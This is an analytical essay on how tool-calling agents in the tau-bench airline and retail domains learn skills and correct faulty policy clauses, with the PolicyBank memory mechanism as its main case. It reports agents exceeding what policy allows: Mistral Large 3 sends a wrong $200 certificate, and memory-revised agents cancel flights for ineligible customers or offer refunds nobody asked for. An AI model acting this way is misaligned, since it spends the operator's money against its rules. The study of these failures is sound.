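# Skill Acquisition and Policy-Gap Resolution: Two Kinds of Learning in Tool-Using Language-Model Agents

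## How can an agent fail by following its rules?

A tool-calling agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions. At an airline's service desk, for instance, it chats with a customer and calls functions that look up a reservation, cancel a flight or send a travel voucher. The operator limits what the agent may do by means of a policy, a document in ordinary English that sets out who may have what, and on which conditions. (In reinforcement learning the same word means a mapping from states to actions. That sense plays no part here.)

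An agent can carry out its instructions badly, for example by overlooking a rule or cancelling the wrong flight. It can also fail by carrying them out well when the instructions themselves are wrong, because whoever wrote them left out an exception or linked two unrelated conditions. Skill acquisition is learning to carry out tasks better, taking the rules as given. Policy-gap resolution is learning which rule departs from what the organisation wants and how to correct it. Choi, Yoon and colleagues drew the distinction in this form in *PolicyBank* (2026) and tried to measure the two kinds of learning separately.

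### τ-bench and its scoring

Their experiments extend *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether agents can deal with customers while following a rulebook. A second language model plays the customer. Its script, which the agent never sees, contains a name, a request and some preferences. The agent has the policy in its prompt and tools that read from or write to a company database. The airline version has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of its tools change the database.

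The software enforces some of the rules. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a card that is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. The airline policy includes a warning that the tools do not check whether a cancellation is allowed, so nothing stops an agent that ignores the cancellation rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in this domain.

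Each task has an answer key, which lists the changes the agent should make to the database and any facts it should tell the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one the listed changes would produce, and searches the agent's messages for the facts. The score is 1 if the databases match and all the facts appear, and 0 otherwise. This method depends on each task having exactly one correct final state, and Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' scripts over repeated trial runs until they believed each task did.

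Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. An agent that processes a return without first asking for the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but leaves the same database as one that asked. A score of 0 can also be the simulated customer's fault. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), the revised version on which Choi and colleagues built, Barres, Dong and colleagues had annotators check 100 airline conversations. In 13 of them, the simulated customer made an error that ruled out success.

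Customer service also needs consistency, and for that Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a baggage task and a refund task four times each, and succeeds at the baggage task every time but at the refund task only twice. Its pass^1 is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 0.75. For pass^2, note that four attempts form six pairs, and that only one pair of refund attempts consists of two successes. The refund task therefore contributes 1/6, and pass^2 is about 0.58. All four refund attempts did not succeed, so pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. In general, a task with c successes in n attempts contributes

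C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with k, while pass^k can only stay level or fall. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in single attempts, yet its pass^8 was below 25%. (Had every task carried the same 61% chance, the figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.)

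### The certificate

In τ²-bench's wording of the airline policy, if a customer "complains about delayed flights in a reservation and wants to change or cancel" it, the agent "can offer a certificate as a gesture", worth $50 per passenger. The agent can do this only "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The customer must also be a silver or gold member, have travel insurance or fly business class. For cancelled flights, the certificate is worth $100 per passenger, and the policy doesn't require a change to the reservation.

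The policy also tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and the version by Barres and colleagues ends by banning compensation for any reason the policy does not list. This ban turns the "if" in "if the customer wants to change or cancel" into "only if". Without it, the policy would leave open what to do for a customer who wants neither, as the original τ-bench text did.

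In Task 2 of the airline set, the simulated customer is Noah Muller, who has gold membership and travel insurance, either of which qualifies him for compensation. Halfway through booking another trip, he complains about a delay on his most recent reservation, a basic economy booking from Boston to Las Vegas for one passenger. In his script, he claims there were three passengers if the agent asks for the number, and he does not ask for compensation. In the answer key, the agent looks up his profile and both of his reservations, then sends him a $50 certificate.

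Cao (2026) examined how current models handled this task in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. GPT-5 withheld the certificate in all four attempts and scored 0 each time. In one attempt, it told the customer that it could issue a certificate for a delay only if the reservation was changed or cancelled because of the delay, which is a fair paraphrase of the clause.

Choi and colleagues put the fault in the clause. A delay is just as much of a nuisance to a customer who keeps the booking, they argue, and the text has wrongly tied compensation to a wish to travel differently. They wrote three new tasks around the same defect, which they call sister tasks of the original. In the plainest of these the customer turns down any offer to change or cancel, and the answer key still contains the $50. (Whether the certificate belongs in the key at all is open to dispute, and τ³-bench, a later revision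 of the benchmark, took it out. To see how the definitions work, it is enough to take the key as given.)

### Two policies and the gap between them

The formal definitions come from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. A state σ is everything that bears on whether an action is allowed: the database records, the conversation so far, the system settings. An action a is a single tool call with its arguments, such as `send_certificate(amount=50)`. A policy is a function ψ that takes a state and an action and returns one of two values:

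ψ(σ, a) ∈ {permit, deny}

During a task, the agent takes a sequence of actions, each in some state. The policy accepts the sequence if it permits every action in the state where the action occurs. Choi and colleagues count a task as a success when the policy accepts the sequence and the sequence fulfils the user's request.

They then distinguish two such functions. The specified policy, π_spec, is the one that the written documents induce. The required policy, π_req, is what the organisation actually wants permitted and forbidden. The policy gap is the set of state-action pairs on which the two disagree:

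Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Let σ be the point at which the agent has confirmed Muller's delay and membership, with his booking still unchanged, and let a be issuing the $50 certificate. The specified policy denies a in σ and the required policy permits it, so the pair (σ, a) lies in the gap. If Muller had asked for compensation and cancelled the trip first, both policies would permit the certificate, and that pair would lie outside the gap. So a clause can be right for most of the customers it covers and still produce a gap.

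The benchmark's airline isn't real, so researchers can't ask it what policy it wants. Choi and colleagues instead treat the answer key as the record of the required policy, reasoning that it preserves what the benchmark's developers intended.

The gap leads to two types of failure. In an execution failure (Type I), the agent produces a sequence that π_spec rejects. Yao and colleagues describe one from the retail domain, where the agent may call the exchange tool only once per order and must first collect all the items to be exchanged. A GPT-4o agent exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the other. In an alignment failure (Type II), the agent follows π_spec faithfully, but the result violates π_req. "Alignment" here means only the fit between the written rules and the wishes of the organisation that wrote them, which is a much narrower sense than in AI safety.

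An agent can obey only the written rule, meet only the requirement, do both, or do neither. Cao's account of Task 2 has examples of three of these combinations, if one reads the clause strictly.

| | Requirement met | Requirement missed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule obeyed | Ordinary success: an eligible customer asks for compensation and cancels after a delay, and the agent then sends $50 | Alignment failure: GPT-5 withholds the certificate from a customer who keeps the booking |
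| Written rule broken | Right result against the rule: Mistral Large 3 sends $50 although the booking stands | Execution failure with a wrong result: Mistral Large 3 sends $200 although the booking stands |

An agent that breaks a bad rule and gets the right result is hard to classify. Mistral Large 3 sent a certificate in two of its four attempts at Task 2. One was for $50 and scored 1. The other was for $200, because the model applied the rate for cancelled flights and counted the passengers on the wrong reservation. There is little reason to credit the successful attempt with insight into what the airline wanted. Cao holds that the clause can also be read leniently, with "after changing or cancelling" describing the usual order of events rather than setting a condition. On that reading, the model broke no rule when it sent the $50. On the strict reading, π_spec rejects the $50 attempt,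 so it is an execution failure under the formal definition but a success under the answer key. The two failure types are therefore not limited to runs that score 0.

This combination is not rare. Without any memory of earlier tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30% of the airline sister tasks in single attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 1%. Choi and colleagues designed these tasks so that following the policy literally leads to the wrong final state, so most of Claude's passes must come from breaking the policy or reading it loosely. Its passes were also unreliable, with a pass^4 of 9%. The two models scored similarly on the original airline tasks, at 62% for Claude and 66% for Gemini, but behaved very differently when a policy clause blocked the correct action. The claim in the conference abstract of *PolicyBank* that policy gaps cause failures "regardless of the agent's task capability" is therefore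 too strong if it means that every competent agent fails alike.

A passing score can also conceal a violation of a rule that nobody wants to change. The agent that skips the customer's confirmation before a return violates both policies and belongs with the execution failures, but because its final database is correct, it scores 1, the same as an agent that did everything properly.

### What permit and deny leave out

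GPT-5's attempts at Task 2 do not fit the current definition of an alignment failure. In the simplest version of such a run, the agent looks up the customer and the reservations, explains the rule and stops. Both policies permit every lookup, so the required policy accepts the sequence, although a Type II failure is supposed to violate it. An agent that called no tools would also comply, because a function that only permits or denies actions cannot reject an empty sequence. The refusal does not count as an action because it is a message to the customer, and the formal action space contains only tool calls.

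Choi and colleagues catalogue four such gaps in the two domains. Besides the certificate, they list a ban on changing destinations that blocks a switch between two New York airports, an insurance clause limited to health and weather, and an exchange rule that stops a customer from swapping a broken chair for an identical one. In all four, the text forbids something that the answer key contains, so an obedient agent fails by not taking a required action. The catalogue has no gaps of the opposite kind, which a permit/deny function would easily catch. For example, if the text allowed refunds that the company did not want, an obedient agent would issue one, and π_req would deny it.

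One solution is to appeal to the other half of the success condition, which requires the sequence to fulfil the user's request. This works for the broken chair, since the customer asks for an identical chair and does not get it. It works less well for Muller, who asked to book one flight and complained about another. His script forbids him to ask for compensation, so unless a complaint counts as a request for a remedy, withholding the certificate does not deny him anything he requested.

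It is cleaner to add obligations, so that a policy specifies which actions the agent must take in a given situation before the conversation ends, as well as which it permits and denies. A sequence of actions then violates the policy if it contains a denied action or omits an obligatory one. If the required policy makes the certificate an obligation, GPT-5 violates the policy by withholding it, and the case is an alignment failure, as Choi and colleagues believe.

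The amendment also reveals a second difference between the text and the key. The clause says that the agent "can" offer a certificate, so even without the condition about changing or cancelling and the ban on unprompted offers, the text would permit the $50 but not require it. An agent that didn't offer the certificate would be following the corrected rule and would still score 0. Choi and colleagues describe the offer as both required and optional. Their introduction paraphrases the clause as an instruction to offer the money. Their clarification, the hand-written statement of the corrected rule, says that the agent "should check eligibility and offer compensation" and later that it "can offer a certificate".

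The benchmark's scoring treats no database change as optional, even where the clause says "can". The agent must make every change in the answer key and no others, because any departure produces a different final state. In Task 27, which depends on the same clause, the key contains a $150 certificate for three passengers. In one attempt, GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the reservation first, changed the flights, and then sent exactly $150. It scored 0 because the key has no flight change. Leaving a certificate to the agent's discretion makes at least two final states acceptable, with and without it, but the key can hold only one.

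So the required policy that the benchmark tests consists of obligations and prohibitions, while the formal definition uses permissions and prohibitions. We can still distinguish the two failures if we widen the definition of an alignment failure to cover any case where the agent does what the written rules require and nothing they forbid, but still omits something the organisation requires or does something it forbids.

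An execution failure calls for practice, because the text already contains the right instruction and the agent only needs to follow it more reliably. Practice does not help with an alignment failure, since an agent that learns to apply the certificate clause perfectly will withhold the certificate every time. Fixing that failure requires finding and correcting the faulty clause.

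## What does an agent learn when it acquires a skill?

A tool-calling agent practices in a loop. It attempts a task, and an answer key, a person or another model determines whether the attempt succeeded. A language model then reads the trajectory, which is the record of the attempt's messages and tool calls, and extracts whatever looks reusable. The system stores this extract, retrieves it when a similar task arrives, and adds it to the agent's prompt to improve the new attempt.

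The retail agent that exchanged one item straight away could not then exchange the other. It needs to follow a procedure of asking the customer to list every item they want to exchange before it calls the exchange tool. With a reminder of this in its prompt, it is more likely to get the next exchange right.

Nothing in this loop changes the model itself. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write the agent's choice of action as

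a = L(q, M, o),

where q is the task instruction, M is a text memory, o is what the agent currently observes, and L is the language model. A memory mechanism improves M and leaves L alone. Training would instead adjust the weights, the numbers inside L that determine its output. Training on one task after another typically damages what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A text memory avoids this, and a developer can read it, correct it or give it to a different model. On the other hand, it only works if the model takes notice of the text. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) makes this point about several such systems: whatever they retrieve is one more input to a language model that still decides each step.

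### Four memory mechanisms

The simplest thing to store is the whole trajectory. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that operate web pages. It converts the description of each stored task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. For a new task, it finds the nearest descriptions and copies their trajectories into the prompt as worked examples. Because raw web pages are long, it first cuts each page down to the relevant parts. On MiniWoB++, a suite of small computer exercises, GPT-3.5 averaged a 99.2% success rate over 64 tasks with demonstrations from only 48 of them.

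The memory in those experiments held demonstrations that existed before the agent started work. Choi and colleagues compared their own system with Synapse, and had Synapse retrieve successful past trajectories in the same way.

Examples help less when they differ more from the new task. Zheng and colleagues also used Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites. Retrieving examples raised GPT-3.5's share of correct steps by 1.4 percentage points on new tasks from familiar websites, but by only 0.2 points in unfamiliar domains. It lowered the share by 0.2 points there for CodeLlama-7B, a smaller model. Zheng and colleagues suspect that examples from unrelated domains influenced the model's choices.

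Agent Workflow Memory keeps less of each run. A model picks out routines that are likely to recur and replaces the particulars with placeholders. For instance, it takes an order for dry cat food and extracts the steps for searching for a product, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. In one run on a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then extended that workflow to look up the place's zip code.

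Wang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on five websites. GPT-4 completed 35.5% of them, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows. The abstraction seems to have mattered little here, because a version that stored the action sequences without generalising them reached 35.6%.

WebArena has no worked examples, so the system learned from its own attempts at the test tasks. A second model judged each attempt, and only those it approved became workflows. The judge makes mistakes, and Wang and colleagues report that wrongly approved attempts can produce incorrect workflows that lower performance.

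An older approach stores programs. *Voyager* (2023) introduced an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and builds up a library of code. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the design, one component picks the next task, another writes a program for it, and a critic checks the result. If the program fails, the agent tries again with the critic's feedback. Only programs that work enter the library, where later programs can build on them.

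A program repeats the same steps even when the situation changes midway. Wang and colleagues tried turning their workflows into functions the agent could call. A flight-booking function could type "New York" into the search box, but it could not choose from the list of nearby airports that then appeared.

*ReasoningBank* (2025) presents a mechanism that draws general strategies from both successes and failures and stores them as text. According to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), the agent judges for itself which attempts succeeded.

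| Mechanism | What it stores | Which attempts it keeps | How later attempts use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Whole trajectories | Successes | Worked examples in the prompt |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Generalised sequences of steps | Attempts that a model judges successful | Guidance in the prompt |
| Voyager | Programs | Programs that pass the critic's check | Code that the agent can run |
| ReasoningBank | Written strategies | Successes and failures | Advice in the prompt |

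An agent can learn from failures even when the rules are not in doubt. In *XSKILL* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted each training task several times. A model extracted workflows from the successful runs. It then compared successful and failed runs, knowing the correct answer, and wrote short tips, each with a condition and a recommended action. For example, a tip might recommend rotating an upside-down image before looking for objects in it. A successful run shows one way to do the task, and comparing it with failed runs helps to identify which step made the difference.

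### What a written skill adds

By 2026, "skill" also meant a document that describes when to use a procedure, which steps to follow and what one needs to know. Several benchmarks from that year test whether agents can write their own skills, either as documents of this kind or as code.

The gains are clearest where the same chain of tool calls keeps recurring. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 126 tasks of this kind, such as running the same analysis on several code repositories. The agent could save a successful chain as a program, and a verifier rejected programs that had syntax errors or returned mostly empty results. With this option, GPT-5.2 solved 114 tasks instead of 109, and it used 79% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on the tasks it solved both ways. It already solved 87% of the tasks without skills, so it mainly learned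 to do the same work with fewer tokens.

When Chen and colleagues let skills call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell to 79%, below its rate with no skills. In one task, compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds, a low-level skill returned an empty field for a rare breed, which crashed the skill that called it and caused the whole task to fail. The benefit of a skill also depends on which model writes it. In a trial on eight hard tasks, skills written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked for all four models that ran them and cut token use by 54% to 81%. Skills written by MiniMax-M2.1 reduced token use by at most 18%, and in the worst case increased it by 48%.

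*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) examined whether an agent needs written skills at all. It arranged 500 subtasks into five streams of 100 (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics), roughly from easy to hard. After each subtask, the agent received feedback from the evaluator and could create or revise skills. In the sequential condition, the agent kept its skills and history for the next subtask, and in the independent condition it started each subtask afresh.

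Three models each worked through all five streams, giving 15 comparisons. Sequential work raised the average score in 13 of them, and the mean gain across all 15 was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer invalid outputs could explain some of this gain. But when Guan and colleagues counted only subtasks with valid outputs in both conditions, the score still rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the mean gain was 0.078.

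However, the sequential agent benefited from both its skills and its memory of earlier subtasks and the feedback on them. Guan and colleagues separated these advantages by adding a condition in which the agent kept its history but could not write skills. Across two models and three domains, the average score was 0.469 for independent work, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with both history and skills. In healthcare, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 0.321 to 0.857 on questions with a short fixed answer, whether or not it wrote skills. So most of the improvement came from seeing the earlier work and its corrections.

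Written skills raised scores on fixed-answer questions in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, which a model graded against a list of criteria, history alone did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills may make the agent stick too closely to earlier solutions. Written skills are still useful despite the near-tie, since an agent that serves customers for years can't keep every conversation in its prompt.

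### Bad skills and badly used skills

When an agent fails with a skill in its prompt, the skill may be bad, or the agent may have ignored or misapplied a good one. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed the measurements in *SkillLearnBench* to distinguish these causes. The benchmark has 20 tasks in 100 variants, and a program checks each result. The researchers kept only variants that an agent without skills solved in at most five of ten runs and an agent with a human-written skill could solve.

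The researchers measured three things. First, a judge model compared the text of the learned skill with a list of key points for the task. Second, the judge compared the agent's steps with those of a successful run, and the researchers recorded what share of the available skills the agent used. Third, the checking program determined whether the agent had solved the task.

Four methods produced the skills, each from a single example of the task:

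- One-Shot writes the skills in a single pass.
- Self Feedback tries the skills out and revises them in the light of the attempt.
- Teacher Feedback lets the agent put questions to a teacher that has access to the human-written skills but doesn't reveal them.
- Skill Creator works through fixed stages of analysis, drafting and checking.

Six models wrote skills with each method, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks with all of them. These are the averages:

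| Source of the skills | Key points covered | Skills used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | – | – | 10.2% |
| One-Shot | 37.3% | 71.0% | 30.4% |
| Self Feedback | 36.6% | 66.9% | 31.1% |
| Teacher Feedback | 40.1% | 60.2% | 27.5% |
| Skill Creator | 41.1% | 84.5% | 27.3% |
| Human authors | 92.8% | 87.7% | 74.5% |

All four methods helped, but none produced skills nearly as good as the human-written ones. The agent used Skill Creator's skills nearly as often as the human-written ones and still failed most tasks, which suggests that the problem was the skills' content. With Teacher Feedback, the agent also left about 40% of the skills unused. The comparison of key points is somewhat unfair to the learned skills, because the judge derived the list partly from the human-written ones, so a skill that took a different valid route would score badly. This doesn't affect the success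 rates. The learned skills worked about as well on new variants as on the example they were learned from, so they weren't simply overfitted to it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the learned skills were missing the core logic of the task.

Learned skills hurt performance in one category, which consists of sorting messy files and running a temperature simulation. The agent solved 16.7% of the variants of these tasks without skills and fewer with every learning method, down to 4.2% with Self Feedback. With human-written skills, it solved 65%. The category contains only two tasks, but the result fits Zhong and colleagues' explanation that a rigid skill can hurt when the task doesn't match its template.

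More revision did not necessarily help either. Zhong and colleagues extended the two feedback methods to four rounds on office tasks. With Self Feedback, the success rate rose after the first revision but then fell sharply, because the agent kept rewriting its skills without learning anything new about the task. With Teacher Feedback, the rate kept rising.

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared skills that an agent writes before its first attempt at a task with skills it writes afterwards, from a summary of the attempt and its grade. In both cases the same model then did the task in a fresh workspace with the skills available. Peng and colleagues ran the benchmark's 100 tasks with five models on two runtimes (the software that connects a model to its tools).

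On the nanobot runtime, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 91.0% without skills, 92.9% with skills written before its first attempt and 94.5% with skills written afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 77.8% without skills, but only 4.8% when it was supposed to write them before its first attempt and 1.0% when it was supposed to write them afterwards. In the last case, it created no skills. Nor were any created in the two other collapses after a first attempt, both on the OpenClaw runtime. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the declines to the quality and fit of the skills, but that cannot explain these three, since there were no skills to use. A breakdown somewhere in the procedure is a more likely cause.

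The small gains are also hard to interpret. Each task ran only once per condition, so a few points could be chance. In a side test on four tasks, the agent scored highest with an empty skill (74.1%), compared with 58.3% with skills it had written beforehand and 54.2% without skills. The second attempt also repeated the same task with the same files, so even a real gain would not show that the skill transfers to a new task. Skills also cost money to write. On a subset of 12 tasks, both procedures cost about three times as much as working without skills, and scores fell slightly.

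### Why successes cannot expose a wrong rule

An agent can learn to carry out a procedure from successes alone. The retail agent sometimes collects all the items before calling the exchange tool, and a stored trajectory of such a run shows the right order. Discarding the failed runs loses some information, but the memory still contains what the agent needs.

When a rule is faulty, an agent's successful runs don't contain what it needs to learn. If an agent obeys the rule, withholds Noah Muller's $50 certificate and scores 0, a memory that keeps only successes discards the run. It might keep a run in which a customer asked for compensation, cancelled after a delay and received $50. When the next customer complains about a delay, the system retrieves that run as an example, which shows the certificate being issued after a cancellation, just as the faulty clause requires. Choi and colleagues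 argue that this kind of memory reinforces behaviour that is "compliant but wrong".

The definitions of the specified policy π_spec and the required policy π_req make the argument exact. Suppose the agent takes only actions that π_spec permits, and the memory keeps only runs in which π_req permits every action. Then every stored state-action pair satisfies

π_spec(σ, a) = π_req(σ, a) = permit,

and no stored pair lies in the policy gap. The stored runs look the same whether the clause is right or wrong, so even a perfect reader could not use them to find the error. The evidence is in the discarded run, where the agent followed every rule and still scored 0.

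Without an answer key, the outcome can be worse. If the model that judges the attempts relies on the same written policy, it will approve the refusal, and Agent Workflow Memory will turn that refusal into a workflow for declining compensation. ReasoningBank keeps failures, but an agent that judges its own attempts by the written policy would record the refusal as a success too. Keeping failures therefore helps only if a person or system judges the attempts by what the organisation wants.

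The argument strictly applies only to agents that obey the rules. A memory of successes would have kept the run in which Mistral Large 3 sent the correct $50 even though the booking was unchanged, and later agents could have used that run as an example of paying a customer who changes nothing. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's passes on the airline sister tasks were probably of the same kind. Yet in the airline tests by Choi and colleagues, neither Synapse nor Agent Workflow Memory raised either model's single-attempt pass rate on sister tasks by more than three points. One possible reason is that a trajectory records what an agent did but not that a clause was wrong. The policy is still in the prompt, so the next agent has an example that conflicts with a rule and no reason to prefer the example.

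## What does an agent learn when it resolves a policy gap?

An agent resolves a policy gap by learning a corrected condition for a rule. In the certificate case, it learns that an eligible customer with a delayed flight can receive $50 whether or not the booking changes. This applies to Noah Muller and every other eligible customer who keeps a delayed booking. Unlike a better procedure, a corrected condition changes which actions are right. That change should apply immediately to every task the rule governs, even tasks that look nothing like the one that exposed the error.

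### Three classes of gap

Choi and colleagues sort their four gaps into three classes. Here is one example of each, with the rule as their clarification corrects it:

| Class | Written rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance refunds a cancellation for health or weather reasons | Travel insurance also refunds cancellations for other reasons |
| Missing exception | A customer can exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | A customer with a defective item can also have an identical one |
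| False dependency | An eligible customer with a delayed flight can have a certificate after changing or cancelling the booking | An eligible customer with a delayed flight can have a certificate |

The first class is for rules whose examples an agent mistakes for a complete list. The insurance clause fits it poorly. The clause grants a refund "if the user needs to cancel given health or weather reasons" and does not present these reasons as examples. Choi and colleagues write that the policy "explicitly limits" the cover. Their complaint is that the list is too short, because the answer keys expect the agent to cancel insured bookings for other reasons, such as a work conflict or job loss.

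In the broken chair case, the policy is missing an exception. The clarification lets the agent send an identical item after confirming the defect and checking the stock. Choi and colleagues also count the airline's ban on changing destinations as a missing exception, but the switch between New York airports could equally be a case of ambiguous scope, since "destination" can mean a city or an airport.

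Their own name for the third class is "logical contradiction", although the certificate clause doesn't contradict anything else in the policy. (For both the chair and the certificate, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, kept the written rule and changed the answer key instead.)

The three corrections are easier to tell apart in logical form. Take the condition under which a rule permits an action:

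- **False dependency:** A ∧ B becomes A. The agent no longer checks whether the customer has changed or cancelled the booking (B), only whether the customer is eligible (A).
- **Missing exception:** D becomes D ∨ E. The new item must be a different option (D), or the old one must be defective (E).
- **Ambiguous scope:** r ∈ S becomes r ∈ S′, where S′ contains all of S and more. The customer's reason r can now come from a longer list.

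Each new condition holds in every case where the old one did, and in some others, so each correction makes the policy more permissive. If a correction goes too far, the agent will do something it should have refused to do.

Even a hand-written correction can change more than its writer intended. The clarification lists only silver and gold members and customers with travel insurance, while the original certificate clause also covers business-class passengers. On its own, the clarification would deny the certificate to a business-class passenger outside those groups.

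### How PolicyBank stores and revises rules

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank, a memory mechanism, to make such corrections. It leaves the policy document unchanged and keeps a separate set of entries on how to interpret it.

Before the first task, a language model reads the policy, the tool definitions and the database schema, which describes what the records contain, and writes the initial entries. Each entry covers one capability of one tool. For example, the cancellation tool can have one entry for cancelling with insurance and another for customers who are not eligible but ask for a waiver. Choi and colleagues chose this level of detail because several rules can apply to one tool, and a lesson about a whole task does not identify which rule is wrong.

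An entry has five parts. For the certificate, a corrected entry would look roughly like this:

- **Trigger:** the customer complains about a delayed flight.
- **Preconditions:** look up the reservation and confirm the delay.
- **Eligibility:** the customer is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business class.
- **Action:** if the customer is eligible, send $50 per passenger; otherwise explain why not.
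- **Key insight:** compensation does not depend on whether the customer changes or cancels the booking.

The last part records the difference between the written policy and the required one. The entries are in plain English, so a person can check them.

During a conversation, the agent fetches entries by calling a tool named `retrieve_policy`. It sees a list of the capabilities in memory, picks the relevant ones and receives their full text. It is instructed to do this before it helps with any new request, and again when the customer's aim changes. The repeat search matters in Muller's conversation because he begins by booking a flight. A search only at the start would find the booking rules and miss the rule on delays. On the airline tasks, Choi and colleagues found that this method did only slightly worse than putting every entry in the prompt. But it depends on the agent remembering to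 call the tool, and they warn that weaker models may make poor use of a good memory.

After the task, a language model acting as reviewer receives the trajectory, the current memory entries, the original policy and a developer's feedback on the attempt. It can add an entry for a situation the memory does not yet cover, revise a wrong or incomplete entry, or leave the memory unchanged. In the experiments the reviewer was always Gemini 3 Pro, even when Claude Opus 4.5 served the customers.

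The reviewer's instructions also help it find faults by listing common patterns in faulty policies, such as rules that link two independent conditions. They illustrate one pattern with insurance that should make cancellation flexible but covers only specific reasons. They also advise that phrases like "if user wants to X" often describe when to check eligibility rather than a condition for it. These hints closely paraphrase the insurance and certificate gaps, so the reviewer does not have to work out for itself that such clauses might be wrong. Still, the hints were not enough by themselves. The instructions for writing the initial entries contain some of the same advice, including a tip to "lean toward allowing the action" for customers with cover, yet the insurance entry stayed strict until the agent failed a task.

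With PolicyBank, Gemini 3 Pro passed 74% of the airline sister tasks in single attempts, up from 1% without memory. As soon as the reviewer had processed the feedback from a failed original task, the agent could usually solve the simplified version and the version with a different customer. It did less well on the third version, which adds complications such as a wrong passenger count. An agent that had the hand-written clarification showed a similar drop, so Choi and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the task rather than a badly learned rule.

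### The history of the insurance entry

Choi and colleagues published three successive versions of one entry, which governs cancellations by customers with travel insurance.

At first the entry followed the text and accepted only health and weather reasons. In Task 44, a customer asks to cancel all future flights longer than four hours, and the answer key cancels insured flights for other reasons. The agent refused and failed the task. The reviewer then broadened the entry, and the agent passed the sister tasks that followed.

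The broader entry was too permissive. In Task 47, the agent cancelled a flight for an ineligible customer, and the reviewer revised the entry again. The new version distinguishes unforeseen events, which insurance covers, from voluntary changes, which it does not. Choi and colleagues describe this as navigation towards the right rule and hold that the entry converged on the true requirement.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own clarification. A short version in the body of the paper extends the cover to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", which agrees with the last entry. The full version in the appendix tells the agent to ask for a reason and to cancel if the customer gives any reason at all. The customer is covered "as long as they state a reason". Here is how the different rules would treat four reasons for cancelling an insured booking:

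| Customer's reason | Original clause | Entry after Task 44 | Entry after Task 47 | Full clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel |
| Loss of a job | Refuse | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel |
| Change of plans | Refuse | Cancel | Probably refuse | Cancel |
| A friend's birthday | Refuse | Cancel | Refuse | Cancel |

The change of plans comes from the simplest sister task of Task 44, in which the correct action is to cancel. A change of plans sounds voluntary, so an agent using the final entry may well get this task wrong. The experiment would not have revealed the problem, because sister tasks always came immediately after their original. The agent therefore passed Task 44's sister tasks with the broad entry, before Task 47 led to the narrower one.

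The birthday example comes from Task 47. According to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for policy-enforcement software, the customer in this task asks to cancel a basic economy flight because of a friend's birthday, and the agent should refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 failed two of five attempts with only the policy in its prompt, so an agent can fail this task without a loosened entry. SASY calls the birthday a trivial reason that insurance doesn't cover, but doesn't say whether the customer had insurance.

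If the booking was insured, the full clarification requires the agent to cancel it, which is the wrong answer in Task 47, so the gold-standard clarification is itself too broad. If the booking was uninsured, the clarification agrees with the answer key, but the reviewer repaired the wrong part of the entry. The customer was ineligible for lack of insurance, whatever the reason for cancelling, so the entry needed a firmer insurance check. Restricting the acceptable reasons would fix Task 47 but would also deny refunds to insured customers who should get them.

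Such swings are more likely because the reviewer receives the current entry and the latest trajectory, but not the trajectories that led to earlier revisions. When it narrowed the entry after Task 47, its only information about Task 44 was what the entry still contained.

### Why corrections overshoot

Choi and colleagues define the aim of the whole process as

Gap(π_spec^(t), π_req) → ∅ as t → ∞,

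where π_spec^(t) is the agent's interpretation of the policy after t tasks. The gap should eventually vanish, but it doesn't have to shrink at every step. The first revision of the insurance entry removed some state-action pairs from the gap, such as cancelling for a customer who has lost a job. It also added new ones, where the entry permitted a cancellation that the required policy denies. The ease with which a changed rule spreads to new tasks is useful when the rule is right and harmful when it is too broad.

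Customer service agents have many chances to make this kind of mistake. One risk that *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers is that an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels will also give them to customers who signed for their goods. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for after its memory linked refunds with high customer ratings.

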